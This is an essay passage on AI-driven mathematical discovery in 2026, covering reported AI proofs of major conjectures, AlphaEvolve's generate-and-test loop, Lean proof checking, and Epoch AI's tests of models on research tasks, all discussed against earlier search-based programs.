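In 1996, EQP, a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, proved that a short set of equations proposed by Herbert Robbins in the 1930s is enough to define Boolean algebra. The search took eight days. Good mathematicians had tried and failed to settle the question, but little else in mathematics depended on it.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture limiting how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. It also best fits the wording of the forecast, because the model both discovered and proved that the expected answer was wrong. In the results that followed, people had usually written down the statement to be proved long before.

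In September OpenAI's model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved. On 6 October the company released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) described the next day in *The Mathocalypse*.

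On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to *n* is about what one would expect if each integer *x* were prime with probability 1/ln *x*, with an error of roughly the square root of *n*. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof takes up 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem forecast has therefore come true several times over, though nearly six decades late.

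### A language model as the generator

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, shows how a language model can fit into generate-and-test. It searches for computer programs, including programs that construct mathematical objects. A run goes like this:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a separate program that gives any candidate a score.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier candidates from its database and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt.
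3. A language model reads the prompt and writes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. The database keeps programs that score well, along with some that are unlike the leaders, so that a single approach doesn't take over.
6. The cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

One problem given to AlphaEvolve was to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions the answer is 12. In eleven dimensions the best known arrangement had 592, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. The test is easy to write: given a list of 593 points, the evaluator checks that no two are closer together than the farthest point is from the centre. A list that passes yields a valid arrangement of spheres, whatever program produced it. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with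 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49 (7 × 7).

These improvements are small, which is typical. When mathematicians later tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

Lenat's AM also searched by editing programs, but small edits tended to make sense only where LISP suited the subject. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human-written code and mathematics, so the programs it edits usually run, and its changes are often sensible in many more fields than set theory. Nobody has to design a new language for each field, as Lenat did for Eurisko.

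The same arrangement works for proofs. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes a system in which a language model suggests strategies and Lean verifies each step. The system solved nine of Erdős's open problems. The checking matters a great deal. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and corrected 14 others. Aaronson noted that by late November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

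### Which limits belonged to search

Hand-written generators, such as the Logic Theorist's four methods, caused much of the early programs' difficulty. Lighthill inferred that the intelligence in such programs must be human. AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program, is a clear counterexample in chess. Given only the rules, it learned from games against itself which moves were worth considering and how to judge positions. It then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. This is close to Simon's account of the chess master, except that nobody can list AlphaZero's patterns, and it can treat two positions as alike without an exact match. This also partly answers Dreyfus's objection.

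Language models are a less clear case because their knowledge comes from human writing. But no programmer selected that knowledge for the problem at hand, and having programmers select knowledge for each problem was the part of the work that did not scale.

Learning hasn't stopped the search tree from growing with each step. Even the expert's rule in the table, with two choices per step, leaves more than a quintillion paths over 60 steps. Some of the theorems of 2026 are about this limit. In a unique game, the solver assigns values to many variables, under constraints that link them in pairs so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If every constraint can be satisfied, the solver can find out quickly by trying each value for one variable and following the consequences. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that the task becomes intractable when a few constraints may fail and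 the solver has to distinguish games in which 99 per cent of the constraints can hold from games in which only 1 per cent can. The proof of his conjecture implies that for many practical problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P equals NP, which few experts believe.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture by Leslie Valiant, which *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains. The permanent of a matrix is a sum of products like the determinant, but without the minus signs. Formulas built from additions and multiplications can compute the determinant in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the matrix's size *n*, but for the permanent the number grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. A better generator can't get around results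 like these, because it can only help with problems that have structure to exploit, as Newell and Simon said in 1976.

Search also still needs a way to test candidate solutions. AlphaEvolve can't begin until a person has written the evaluator, and Lean confirms a theorem only as someone has translated it into Lean's language. William Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, was more concerned about whether theorems are translated correctly than about bugs in Lean.

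### The four conditions applied to current systems

The AI proofs of 2026 easily satisfy the condition of novelty and value. Mathematicians don't get a proof's full value until they understand it, and that takes longer. Aaronson wrote in October that humans had apparently understood almost none of OpenAI's new results yet. But experts soon understood another AI proof, of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and one of them called its implications "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

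The best evidence of unconventional thinking is the Unique Games proof. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for many years, described the proof in messages that Aaronson published. Proofs in this area use codes that turn each possible value of a variable into a long string of bits, so that checking a few bits can expose a false string. The classic "long code" has one bit for every yes-or-no function of the value, so eight possible values require 2^8, or 256, bits. Moshkovitz wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" by a recursive construction, and that the code was neither the long code nor the later short one. She also found the paper horribly written, and complained that it relied on earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results.

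The AI proof's new code is a real invention, but others had already thought to look for one. Three weeks earlier, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had rushed out a proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, after seven years of Minzer's work on related problems. Huxiu reported that their proof also used a new code construction. In Boden's terms, the AI proof looks more like a bold exploration of an existing approach than a transformation of it. Other results contradict accepted ideas more directly. The points-in-the-plane result overturned what Erdős had expected, and one of OpenAI's October proofs settled a question Aaronson had helped to pose, with the opposite answer to the one most people in his field expected.

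In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six newer models tasks from its own research. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and prefer their own output to better work by people.

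These findings are compatible with the new code, which shows that a model can produce an original construction but not how often this happens. OpenAI published its successes, whereas Epoch AI chose its tasks beforehand and counted the failures. Results also depend on how ideas can be tested. A proof checker gives a definite answer to every attempt, so a system can discard a thousand bad ideas and keep one good one. An experiment on a training method costs money and gives a noisy result. For a research report, the only test may be the model's own judgement, which Epoch AI found to be biased, and a model that accepts its first attempt does very little search.

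Persistence varies for the same reason. Given a checker and a large budget, current systems can keep going far longer than the Logic Theorist, but people still decide how much effort a problem deserves. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked Claude in the summer to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it improved a long-standing bound on how many zeros of Riemann's function obey the hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that, in the successful attempt, Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one in which two ideas might work together, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

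None of the famous problems meets the condition of vagueness, because Riemann, Khot and Valiant had stated theirs precisely, and stating them well was a large part of their achievement. Claude's detour to a related question in the summer is a modest sign of problem finding, comparable to the subproblems that the Logic Theorist generated. Epoch AI's tasks came closer to being vague, and the models struggled even to identify which of their findings mattered. Moshkovitz imagined a future in which mathematics would be "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, because AI could help to check and implement those ideas. In that future, people would still do the part of the work that Simon's critics said search had left out.
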